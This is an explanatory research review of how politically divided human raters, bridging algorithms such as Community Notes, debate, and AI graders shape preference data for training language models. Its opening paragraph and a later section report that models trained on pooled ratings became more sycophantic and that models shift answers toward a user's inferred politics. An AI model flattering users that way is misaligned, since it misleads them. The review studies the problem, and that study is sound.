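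Training on pooled ratings can also reward flattery. AI graders scored both models trained on PRISM ratings about half a point higher for sycophancy, on a ten-point scale, than the other two models. Each extra point of sycophancy went with a 2.25-point higher rating from participants, with length and other traits held constant. Taking a clear position made no difference to how much people liked a conversation. Kirk and colleagues don't show that personalisation made the flattery worse, but a personalised model has more information about what would flatter each user.

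Separate rewards are easier to defend for questions about values. For example, two people may reasonably want different essays about abortion, but developers could still require the same factual claims in both.

### Removing noise without removing a minority

Ali and colleagues and Chua and colleagues oppose filtering out disagreement because the minority's ratings may express a legitimate view. The case for filtering is that some ratings don't express a stable view. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that standard training assumes each answer has a fixed probability of being preferred, and treats disagreement as noise around it. The datasets available to researchers typically contain only the prompt, the answers and the choice, so they can't check whether a rater would have chosen differently on another day. It is also unknown whether the kind of filtering Ghafouri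 and colleagues tried would improve a reward model.

Testing raters against their own earlier judgements instead of against the majority can address both concerns. In the Dawid–Skene example, a party Y rater gives the party's answer 90% of the time, and so would repeat an earlier judgement about 82% of the time but match a party X rater only 18% of the time. A filter based on agreement with the majority would remove this rater, while one based on repeated items would not. Keeping the rater is right on a value question, but on a contested fact it may also keep a consistent error.

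Developers can choose among these options later only if they store each rating, an anonymous code for the rater and any repeated judgements. A dataset that contains only majority labels can't be reweighted by group or checked for consistency.

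## Would different raters or a different rating task give better feedback?

For contested facts, the best-supported change is to have raters look up evidence before they judge. This brings the ratings of liberals and conservatives closer to each other and to those of professional journalists. Value questions have no right answer to look up, so developers have to change who rates, how they combine the ratings or what they ask. Most of the research on these changes uses ratings of news articles, factual claims and social media posts. None of the studies below used the improved ratings to train a reward model.

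### Agreement across party lines

Community Notes, X's system of volunteer corrections, also has volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system launched in 2021 as Birdwatch, and at first a note passed if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful".

Partisan rating soon became a problem on Birdwatch. An early study by Allen, Martel and Rand, summarised in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025), found that users were more likely to write notes on posts by people from the other party. They also tended to rate notes from their own side as helpful and notes from the other side as unhelpful. Partisan volunteers can still be good at spotting false content, as Martel and colleagues found with flagging, but under a simple vote the side with more volunteers could decide which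 notes appeared.

In February 2022 Twitter replaced the vote with a rule that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model behind it:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. The terms mean the following:

- **μ** is a constant for how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
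- **i_u**, the rater's intercept, is how lenient this rater is.
- **i_n**, the note's intercept, is how helpful raters find the note beyond what their leniency and viewpoints explain.
- **f_u and f_n**, the rater's and the note's factors, place both on one line. Their product is positive if rater and note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, and gives similar factors to people who rated the same notes alike. It chooses the numbers that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, which is 0.15 times each squared intercept and 0.03 times each squared factor. Because the penalty on intercepts is five times larger, the model attributes support to a shared viewpoint wherever it can. A note passes only if its intercept is at least 0.40.

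Suppose that μ and i_u add up to 0.3 for every rater, that left-wing raters have a factor of −1, and that right-wing raters have a factor of 1. Three notes have ten ratings each:

| Note | Left-wing raters who call it helpful | Right-wing raters who call it helpful | Average support | Note intercept | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.20 | No |
| Broad | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.49 | Yes |
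| Rated by one side | 10 of 10 | No ratings | 100% | 0.12 | No |

The partisan and broad notes have the same average support. The model gives the partisan note a factor of −0.5, which raises the predicted rating by 0.5 for the left and lowers it by 0.5 for the right. That explains most of its support and leaves an intercept of only 0.20. The broad note's supporters come from both sides, so their viewpoints can't explain its support, which goes into the intercept instead. Everyone who rated the third note liked it, but they were all on the left. Their ratings could reflect its quality or its politics, and the unequal penalties lead the model to attribute them mostly to politics.

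The intercept corrects for a lopsided set of raters, but a partisan gap in the ratings doesn't by itself lower it. If all five left-wing raters and three of five right-wing raters had called the partisan note helpful, its average support would still be 80% and its intercept would be 0.49, the same as the broad note's. X now also rejects notes whose factor is 0.5 or more in either direction, but this note's factor would be about 0.2.

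Twitter's own surveys suggest that bridging chose better notes than the vote. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% vote, the figure was 22%. Bridging also raised the share of people who found the notes helpful, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. Twitter used this survey to choose between the algorithms, so it probably overstates how well bridging works. In April 2022, with new notes and new participants, people who saw notes chosen by bridging were about 26% less likely to agree with the post.

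The new rule may also have changed how people rated. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after it. It measured how cleanly contributors' ratings of one another's notes split them into two opposing camps, on a scale where 1 is a perfect split. Ratings became less predictably partisan, with the score falling from 0.740 to 0.649, and the score also fell among contributors who were active in both periods. But people also became more critical, as the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%.

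A banner had told contributors that a majority would no longer decide, which may have given them less reason to vote with their side. If so, AI developers might reduce partisan rating just by telling raters how their ratings will be combined. But Bertani and colleagues had no comparison group, and the pool of contributors was growing at the same time. Ten independent evaluators gave notes from after the change higher scores on average, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.155).

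### Accurate notes that X never shows

Most notes never pass, and notes on contested topics pass least often. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 2.3 million notes that each had at least five ratings:

| Topic | Notes that X published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Guns | 11.3% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Climate | 8.7% |
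| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |
| All notes | 10.85% |

These rates cover bad notes as well as good ones, and people may write worse notes about elections than about scams. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked whether notes were accurate for its report *How X's Community Notes System Falls Short on Misleading Election Claims* (2024). It examined 283 misleading posts about American elections and found that 209 (74%) had an accurate note that X wasn't showing. The group's headline describes this as 74% of accurate notes, but it is a share of posts. Only 20 of the 283 posts displayed any note. Even if all 20 were accurate, X was showing an accurate note on only 9% of the posts that had one (20 of 229). A shortage of ratings can't easily explain this, because the group had selected posts whose notes had more than 150 ratings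 in total.

A more recent case involved a claim that anyone could check. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. He had gained 21,870 votes, but an automated news feed had updated some other candidates' totals a minute before his. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that repeated the claim. Fifty-one of the notes correctly refuted it, many with links to official results, but X showed none of them. Nearly all had plenty of ratings, but the raters didn't agree. DiResta concludes that when one side is motivated to believe a false claim, its disagreement can block a basic fact-check.

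The algorithm also misses helpful notes when every rater is honest. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings. When 2,000 honest raters each judged all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. When the ratings were as sparse and uneven as on X, it left more than 40% unpublished, although the simulated notes also varied more in quality. Once about 12% of raters deliberately marked down every helpful note they saw, the algorithm published no helpful notes.

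### Would bridging suit preference data?

AI developers could adapt bridging to preference pairs by adding a political term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(rA − rB) + f_u × (gA − gB)]))

Here f_u is the rater's political position, and gA and gB are the positions of the two answers. The political term would account for the part of each choice that comes from the rater agreeing with an answer's politics. Developers would then train the language model on the r scores alone.

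Nobody appears to have trained a reward model this way. The closest use of the rule on AI text is on X, where AI now drafts some notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) measures how helpful these notes are by their intercepts.

Preference datasets usually have too few ratings per item for the original method. The Birdwatch model excluded notes with fewer than five ratings, and the rest averaged 18, while many preference pairs have only one to five. But a developer has two advantages over X. It can assign items to raters instead of waiting for volunteers to choose them, which avoids much of the sparse and uneven ratings in Truong and colleagues' simulations. And a reward model uses the text of the answers, so it could learn from other answers which phrases and positions appeal to each side, instead of estimating each answer's position from that answer's ratings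 alone.

A harder problem is that rewarding cross-party approval can favour vague answers about contested facts. Suppose one answer says plainly that the claim about Pratt's votes is false, and another says that some people have raised questions about the count. If many right-wing raters reject the plain answer and few raters on either side object to the vague one, the vague answer gets the higher score. Cross-party approval is a reasonable target on value questions, such as whether to restrict abortion, where an answer can be helpful to both supporters and opponents.

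Developers could instead use bridging as a filter and keep only the pairs on which both sides agree. That would remove many of the contested pairs and have the same drawbacks as dropping those ratings deliberately.

The original algorithm also removed some raters before its final calculation. It kept only raters whose early ratings matched its provisional verdicts at least 66% of the time, and it excluded people who had written poorly rated notes. Together these filters removed about half of all raters. Like other filters based on agreement with the majority, they can exclude a minority that is right.

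### Whom should a balanced panel balance?

A developer that chooses its own raters can avoid much of this machinery by recruiting equal numbers from each side. The plain average of a balanced panel's ratings ranks the notes in the earlier example in the same order as the intercept does. Balanced crowds also match fact-checkers about as well on political news as on other news.

Resnick and colleagues recruited a politically balanced panel to judge news articles for their study of evidence searches. They classed people as liberal only if they both leaned liberal and leaned towards the Democrats, used the equivalent test for conservatives, and classed everyone else as moderate. Eighteen people from each group rated each article. Mechanical Turk had more liberals than conservatives, so the typical conservative had to rate more articles than the typical liberal. In one part of the study, 184 liberals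 and 107 conservatives supplied equal numbers of ratings. Even when a panel is balanced on every article, one side's ratings can therefore come from fewer people, which gives each person's quirks more influence.

If recruiting equal numbers is too difficult, a developer can average each side's ratings separately and take the midpoint of the two averages. This is less precise than using a balanced panel of the same size. With 40 raters from one side and 10 from the other, and equally varied opinions on both sides, the midpoint is only as precise as one from a balanced panel of 32. The smaller group also has to be typical of its side, and weighting can't guarantee that.

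On some topics, party may be the wrong trait to balance raters on. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the Community Notes model with two factors for each rater and note instead of one. The first factor largely followed left–right politics. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding the second factor reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while adding a third reduced it by only another 0.3%. The second factor mattered most for notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine.

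This second division also affects which notes X publishes. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second factor and 11.7% of those that divided them most. The label "trust" is inferred from the topics, and the researchers didn't ask raters about it. But if the label is right, a panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could still include very few people who distrust health agencies, and so miss the main source of disagreement about vaccines.

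Adding more dimensions quickly makes a panel expensive. Two parties and two levels of trust make four groups, and some of these may be rare. The developer also has to decide whether a small group with an unusual view should get as many seats as a large one. More seats could help on a contested fact, because the group may know something or notice errors that others miss. On a value question, equal seats give each member of the small group more influence than each member of the large one, which the developer would have to justify.

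Using the panel only for prompts that a classifier flags saves much of the cost. In the earlier example, where the classifier flags 590 of 10,000 prompts, a panel of 16 at $1 per rating would cost $9,440 for the flagged prompts and $160,000 for all 10,000.

### Looking for evidence before rating

Resnick and colleagues tested whether raters judge better when they have to consider outside evidence. They started with 374 news articles, of which 368 were still online when four journalists came to rate them. The articles came from Allen and colleagues' study and from Godel and colleagues' collection. Raters scored how misleading each article was, from 1 to 7, under one of three conditions:

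1. **Read only:** they opened the article and rated it.
2. **Search:** they also looked for evidence online and submitted the best link they found.
3. **Review links:** they read up to four links that people in the search condition had found, including the most popular among liberals and the most popular among conservatives.

The partisan measure in the table is the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sides' scores rose and fell together perfectly. The separate figures for political and non-political articles cover only Allen and colleagues' collection.

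| | Read only | Search | Review links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals with conservatives, all articles | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Liberals with conservatives, political articles | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Liberals with conservatives, non-political articles | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| One rater with one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Raters needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Raters needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 | More than 54 |

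Searching helped most on political articles, where the two sides had differed most. Some difference remained, but part of it was ordinary noise: even the ratings of two random groups of 18 searchers correlated at 0.94 rather than 1. Evidence doesn't narrow the gap on every kind of news, since agreement between liberals and conservatives hardly changed on Godel and colleagues' articles (0.83, 0.83 and 0.85).

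A correlation can also miss part of a partisan gap. If conservatives scored every article one point more misleading than liberals did, the two groups' scores would still correlate perfectly. This matters more for a system that acts on the scores than for preference pairs, where the rater only compares two answers.

Reviewing shared links brought the two sides closest together overall, but with five or more raters, the average score from those who searched separately was closer to a journalist's. Resnick and colleagues suspect that people who read the same links made the same mistakes. They suggest having raters search for themselves and also see what people with other politics have found.

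About 16 searchers can outperform three journalists, but this may not hold for politics. On the 109 political articles, about 15 searchers matched two journalists, but even 54 failed to match three. The smaller sample makes this estimate uncertain. It also took fewer liberals than conservatives to match the journalists, which could reflect better judgement, a slant they share with journalists, or both.

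The search condition may have attracted better raters as well as making them work harder. Its instructions were more complicated, and only 28% of the people assigned to it qualified, compared with 41% in the read-only condition. But 39% qualified in the condition with ready-made links, so differences in who qualified probably don't explain why evidence narrowed the partisan gap there.

The raters earned 50 cents per article for reading and $1 for either kind of research. By the figures in the table, matching one journalist would take eight readers or four searchers, costing $4 either way. Searchers have the advantage when a developer wants something better than one journalist, because about seven of them could match two journalists, while 54 readers couldn't.

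Raters would often need longer to check a chatbot's answer than a news article's main claim. An answer about immigration may contain ten claims, and a false one may be only a small part of it. Developers could ask raters to check only the claims on which the two answers differ, since a mistake that both answers share doesn't affect which is better. Resnick and colleagues' raters judged articles that were weeks or months old, so searching may help less with breaking news.

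### Listening to two AI debaters

Instead of searching, raters could hear the evidence from AI systems that argue opposite sides. The idea is that a false argument should be harder to defend when an opponent is trying to expose it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using 121 true or false claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical ones.

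The researchers screened 650 Americans and chose 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. In each session, the participant first judged a claim true or false. In the debate condition, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, with references, and the participant could question them. In the comparison condition, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one verdict, which was wrong about half the time. In both conditions, the participant then judged the claim again.

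| Participants | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

After a debate, participants were right about 10 percentage points more often than after hearing a single adviser. The advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream participants, who already accepted the scientific consensus, and 4.7 points for sceptical ones, though the second figure could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The advantage was larger for mainstream participants because the single adviser made them less accurate.

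Combining the paper's detailed results shows that when the single adviser argued for the correct verdict, mainstream participants ended up right 86% of the time and sceptical ones 82%. When the adviser argued for the wrong verdict, mainstream participants were right only 29% of the time, compared with 47% for sceptical ones. Sceptics seem to have been harder to mislead, perhaps because they were more suspicious of a confident adviser who cited scientific references. This is uncertain, since a test of whether the effect of debate differed between the groups was not significant (p = 0.13).

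The two groups also started out almost equally accurate, so most of the claims probably didn't involve the beliefs that divided them. Someone can distrust vaccines and still judge correctly how well cloth masks work. The experiment shows that debate can help people with different general outlooks, but it is weaker evidence that debate helps with claims one side feels it must reject, such as the one about Pratt's votes. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

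The single adviser is a weak comparison, because a developer probably wouldn't give raters an adviser that is wrong half the time. It would be more useful to compare debate with raters who spend the same time searching for evidence. The sessions took about 11 minutes each, roughly 18 times as long as lay raters spent on each article in Allen and colleagues' study. Debate also suits questions with one correct verdict better than preference pairs, where both answers may be partly right. Developers could use debate for a single disputed claim and then let raters compare the full answers.

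Counterarguments only help people who engage with them. In Mohammadi and Yasseri's experiment, 893 participants wrote notes on political posts and then revised them after comments from GPT-4. Some comments supported the note, some argued against it and others restated it. Participants used the opposing comments less than the supportive ones. But among people who engaged with the comments, the opposing ones were the most likely to improve the note, as judged by both Democrats and Republicans. Raters who listen to a debate might also need a reason to engage with it, such as having to write down the best argument against their choice.

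### Asking which way an answer leans

Raters who can't agree on which political answer is better may still agree on which is more left-wing. In one American study, 10,007 people compared pairs of answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics, making 180,126 judgements of political slant. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. They judged one widely used model to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics.

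Which answer a rater prefers depends on the rater's own political position, while judging an answer's slant is closer to describing it. Suppose positions run from −10 (left) to 10 (right), with a Democrat at −6 and a Republican at 6. Answer A is at −4 and answer B is at 2. If people prefer the answer closer to their own position, the Democrat chooses A and the Republican chooses B, but both can see that A is further left.

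Raters' own politics may still affect where they place the centre. Suppose each person's idea of neutral shifts a quarter of the way towards their own position, to −1.5 for the Democrat and 1.5 for the Republican. Both would still call answer A left-leaning, but an answer at −1 would look slightly right-wing to the Democrat and left-wing to the Republican. Judgements of slant should therefore be less reliable the closer an answer is to neutral. A developer could reduce this problem by asking which of two answers leans further left, which doesn't require raters to locate the centre, and by using a balanced panel to decide where neutral lies.

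Describing a text's politics is also easier than predicting other people's reactions to it. Raters did poorly when they had to guess what their opponents would find offensive. But partisans can still answer a question about slant strategically. Some may exaggerate how left-wing a text is if they know that developers will train the model away from whatever raters call left-wing.

The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance. The models then expressed more ambivalence, participants judged their answers more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Developers can therefore act on these judgements, at least by instructing models. The study doesn't show what would happen if a reward model learned from the judgements, or whether the more ambivalent answers were more useful.

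Rewarding perceived neutrality on contested facts could produce the false balance described earlier, because members of a party that rejects a well-established finding may see a plain statement of it as slanted. The researchers doubt that such reactions explain their results, because their topics mostly involved trade-offs between values and members of both parties saw a slant. They caution that perceived slant is only one of several criteria for judging political answers.

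Developers could therefore ask about accuracy and slant separately. Raters would first check the claims on which two answers differ, using evidence from several sources. A balanced panel would judge which way each answer leans only if the two were equally accurate. For a question about vaccine safety, the first step would usually decide between the answers. For an essay on abortion law, raters would first remove false medical claims, and the panel would then judge whether the essay treats both sides fairly.

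## Can written rules and AI graders replace raters on political topics?

Written rules and AI graders can replace raters in checking whether a political answer meets a standard already chosen, and they do this more consistently than people. But different AI graders can make the same errors, and people still have to decide what a fair answer looks like.

People first write rules for how a model should handle political questions. A language model, called the grader, then uses those rules to score one or more answers to a question. Developers use the score either as a reward in training or to evaluate a finished model. A grader that works well in evaluation may still fail in training, where the model has many thousands of chances to find answers that the grader overrates.

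### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2024 with reinforcement learning that rewards answers that fit written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect traditional values alongside more progressive views. Anthropic calls the process experimental and doesn't explain who or what judges how well an answer fits a trait, or how much these rewards count compared with human ratings.

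In Anthropic's separate evaluation, a model receives two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the responses. The main measure, even-handedness, is whether both responses are similarly deep, engaged and well supported by evidence.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with five questions on each topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One charged question is why the United States is "funding racist border militarization". The grader checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one of several legitimate viewpoints, and refusing without a good reason.

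| | Anthropic, November 2025 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics | About 500 on 100 topics |
| Grader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 thinking |
| What it scores | Even-handedness, mention of opposing views, refusals | Five kinds of bias |
| Check on the grader | Two other AI graders | Model answers written to the company's own standard |
| Main result | 94–97% even-handed for four models, 89% for GPT-5, 66% for Llama 4 | About 30% less bias in GPT-5 models than in earlier ones |

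OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Those answers include recipes and computer code, so the rate among political answers could be higher. If 1% of all answers concern politics, up to 1% of those could show signs of bias.

The company built the test to help train and evaluate its models, but doesn't explain how it uses the test in training. Anthropic's comparison also covers models from Google, xAI, Meta and OpenAI, but a score for Gemini's behavior doesn't show how Google trained it.

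Anthropic mentions human graders but doesn't say how many there were, how it chose them or how they leaned politically. OpenAI doesn't describe any raters. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether written rules have replaced human ratings on political prompts at either company or only supplement them.

### How far can developers trust the grades?

AI graders agree with one another more often than people do. In Anthropic's checks of whether pairs of answers were even-handed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar test agreed with one another 85% of the time.

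Most pairs passed, so some of this agreement would arise by chance. The six models' scores average about 90%. If each score is the share of pairs that passed, chance agreement is 82%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be about 0.56 for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 and 0.67 for the two Claude models. For the human graders it would be 0.17, if they saw a similar mix of pairs. The correction lowers all three figures but widens the AI graders' lead over the human graders.

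However consistent the grades are, even-handedness can conflict with accuracy on contested facts. Suppose one user asks for evidence that childhood vaccines are safe and another for evidence that they are dangerous. An accurate model would give much stronger evidence in the first answer, and a grader looking for equally strong evidence in both could mark it down. Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its aims for Claude, but none of the three scores measures it. OpenAI's rule about one-sided coverage applies only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, so its grader must first decide whether they do.

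Graders can also share a political lean. Khetan and Khetan chose three graders from different parts of the political range they had found among models: Grok 4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 mini. The three agreed closely (kappa of 0.84 to 0.91). They also gave the balanced answer similar scores (mean 15.5, standard deviation 1.6), so averaging their scores doesn't remove that leftward error.

If graders place every answer 15 points too far left, the error cancels out when a developer compares two answers' scores. But training that rewards scores close to zero will favour answers that are right of centre. This evidence comes from a single answer, however, and the researchers may have misjudged where its centre lay.

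AI graders could plausibly share a political lean, because most models lean left on political tests. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* found that models' answers can also shift with the user's apparent politics, so the wording of a grader's instructions might shift its grades in a similar way.

AI graders' ratings can be checked against human judgements, and so far the two match moderately. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared a panel of three AI graders with three volunteers from the researchers' lab, who placed 100 answers on a seven-point scale from left to right. The panel's average correlated with the volunteers' average at 0.626, so each accounts for about 39% of the variation in the other. The researchers deliberately chose answers from the condition where the AI graders agreed least, which probably lowered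 the correlation. Noise in the volunteers' ratings may also explain some of the mismatch.

*AI's Political Architecture*, an essay about a survey in which Americans judged the slant of chatbot answers, argues that AI grades often differ from the public's view. Survey participants saw Grok as the most left-leaning of the major models, but Khetan and Khetan's graders placed it furthest to the right, and Anthropic's test gave Grok 4 an even-handedness score of 96%.

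These results may be compatible. The survey used open questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, while Anthropic's test used requests from opposing sides. A model could write equally good essays for both sides and still lean left when nobody asks it to take a side. The tests may also have used different versions of Grok. Still, a developer's view of the same product would depend heavily on which test they relied on.

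The essay also objects that companies are grading their own products and that the public is unlikely to trust the results. Its author, who advises Meta on other matters, would rather have representative samples of Americans judge the answers. Self-grading isn't always flattering, though. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), several AI graders compared Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, and even Grok rated Grokipedia as less neutral. But the choice of grader substantially changed the measured bias, and the study didn't check the grades against human ones.

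Using several graders from different developers is a sensible precaution, but Kohli's test of nine graders showed that it offers less protection than one would expect from the number of graders. A developer could instead give graders opposing political personas, as Rahman and colleagues did with AI judges in a debate study, but simulated partisans tend to exaggerate real divisions.

### Do graders react to names?

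An AI grader can give the same answer every time and still judge a statement by its apparent source. Vallejo Vera and Driggers showed this with the 200 immigration statements from the Austrian experiment on human coders. They had two ChatGPT models and two Llama models each classify every statement under each of four party labels and without a label, and repeat the whole task ten times.

Each model classified very consistently across the ten runs, with alpha close to 1 for the Llama models and 0.78 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least consistent. Yet the Green party label raised the chance of a "positive" classification by 14 percentage points, and the far-right FPÖ's label raised the chance of a "negative" one by 17 points. The centre-left SPÖ's label raised the chance of a "positive" classification by 7 points, although centrist labels had no detectable effect on people.

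How the models compare with people depends on the calculation. By the same method, the Green label's effect is 22 points for people and 46 points for the models. The lower figure of 14 comes from a more cautious estimate that doesn't adjust for differences between the statements.

The labels also affected how well the models matched human coders. GPT-4o's agreement with the coders (alpha) was 0.68 on statements labeled SPÖ but 0.37 on statements labeled FPÖ. A developer who tested the grader only on statements from mainstream parties would overestimate how well it handled statements from other parties.

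These models date from 2023 and 2024, and a newer study found a much weaker effect. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 compared pairs of answers about international conflicts and scored them for five kinds of bias. Hiding the countries' names changed the scores only slightly, and using a grader from another developer led to the same main conclusions.

The improvement may come from the newer model or from the task. The instructions required Claude to support each score with quotations from both answers, which leaves less room to guess from a name than classifying one vague sentence does. The study also concerned countries, so party names may still affect grades. Developers can easily test their own graders by swapping the names in an answer and checking whether the grade changes.

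### Should political questions go to AI graders?

The best evidence on dividing the work between people and AI comes from preference data in general. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a large collection of preference pairs and used it to train reward models. A small team of trained raters first produced reference labels, following written guidelines and using search engines and language models to check facts. The researchers then relabelled the same pairs in four ways and measured how often each matched the reference:

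| Who chose the better answer | Objective preferences | Subjective preferences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI guided by human labels | 87% | 77% |
| AI guided by human labels for similar pairs | 93% | 84% |

AI alone trailed people by 6 points on objective preferences and 13 points on subjective ones, so human judgement seems to add most where there is no clear right answer. AI graders that saw similar pairs already labelled by people closed the gap and did best on both kinds of preference.

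The comparison favours the combined methods, because people produced the reference labels with AI assistance. Liu and colleagues also discarded pairs when raters couldn't tell which answer was better, which probably removed some of the most divisive ones. Their subjective category means "potentially controversial", so it could include disputes about poems as well as abortion, and they give no separate figures for politics. With fewer than 20 raters, the reference labels also can't represent a divided public.

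A separate experiment compared how different labelling methods affected the reward model trained on the results. Filtering the data with AI alone raised the model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. The AI graders included models such as GPT-4o, which are much weaker than current ones, so the gap may have narrowed.

Written guidance can make human raters more useful as well as replace them. When raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The improvement was 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on what a good answer to that prompt needed, and 3.2 points when they had the full guidelines and search tools.

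Liu and colleagues noticed that when they mixed pairs reflecting opposite preferences, the reward models tended to learn superficial patterns, such as the format of the text, though they did not study this thoroughly. If this holds for politics, pooling two parties' ratings could teach the reward model something irrelevant as well as cancel out their views.

Developers can also use a stronger AI judge only when the reward model is uncertain. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a fast reward model to compare most pairs of answers and a slower, more capable AI judge, DeepSeek-R1, to compare the rest.

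The method separates two reasons for doubt. The reward model may be unsure because people disagree about the pair, or because the pair is unlike anything in its training data. Xu and colleagues measure only the second kind when deciding where to send a pair. They calculate

adjusted score gap = raw score gap / u

where u is at least 1 and rises as the pair becomes less familiar. With a raw gap of 2, a familiar pair (u = 1) gives the favoured answer an 88% chance of winning. An unfamiliar one with u = 1.4 gives it 81%. If u exceeds a chosen threshold, the pair goes to the judge.

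On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy rose from 87.3% to 89.2% when the judge handled the least familiar 9% of comparisons. Sending the judge the same number of comparisons chosen at random gave 87.5%, and sending it all of them gave 92.3%. On a harder test, sending the judge 44% of comparisons raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%. Most of that gain came from mathematics and code, where an answer can be right or wrong. On safety questions, accuracy rose only from 91.2% to 92.7%, though there was less room for improvement.

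A pair about gun control that splits raters evenly would have a raw gap near zero. If the training data contained many similar pairs, though, u would be low and the pair would not be sent to the judge. Xu and colleagues intend this because they expect an AI judge to help little when people really disagree. But a general-purpose reward model might send many political pairs to the judge simply because its training data contained so few. The judge's choice is then treated as almost certain unless it returns a tie, so one model's opinion could replace the views of a divided public.

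Neither study supports sending a question to AI graders because it is political. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives some reason to keep people involved in subjective judgements, and Xu and colleagues' results give a reason to use a strong judge on unfamiliar questions with right answers. They point out that their method could also send uncertain pairs to people. To test routing by topic directly, a developer could have AI graders and a balanced panel judge the same neutral questions, contested facts and value questions, then compare their accuracy on the facts and their slant on the value questions.

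### Who writes the rules?

Written rules move the political dispute from the raters to whoever writes the rules. Anthropic tells Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but someone must still decide where consensus exists. The advantage of published rules is that outsiders can read them and object, whereas they can't see why an anonymous rater preferred one answer. The public may still disagree with the rules, as OpenAI found with its own rules on political content.

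The US government is an example of a political authority writing the standard. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The neutrality rule singles out an idea that mainly one side supports. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the order forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

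*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the budget office's memo to agencies, leaves out the reference to DEI. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Sellers must supply basic documents, such as a summary of the model and its risks, and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, and the memo suggests pairs of political prompts as one method. It sets no passing score, and its list of possible disclosures doesn't mention who rated the model's answers.

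Departments then began writing the principles into their procedures. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) made them mandatory for its purchases, and in October the Pentagon issued contract templates.

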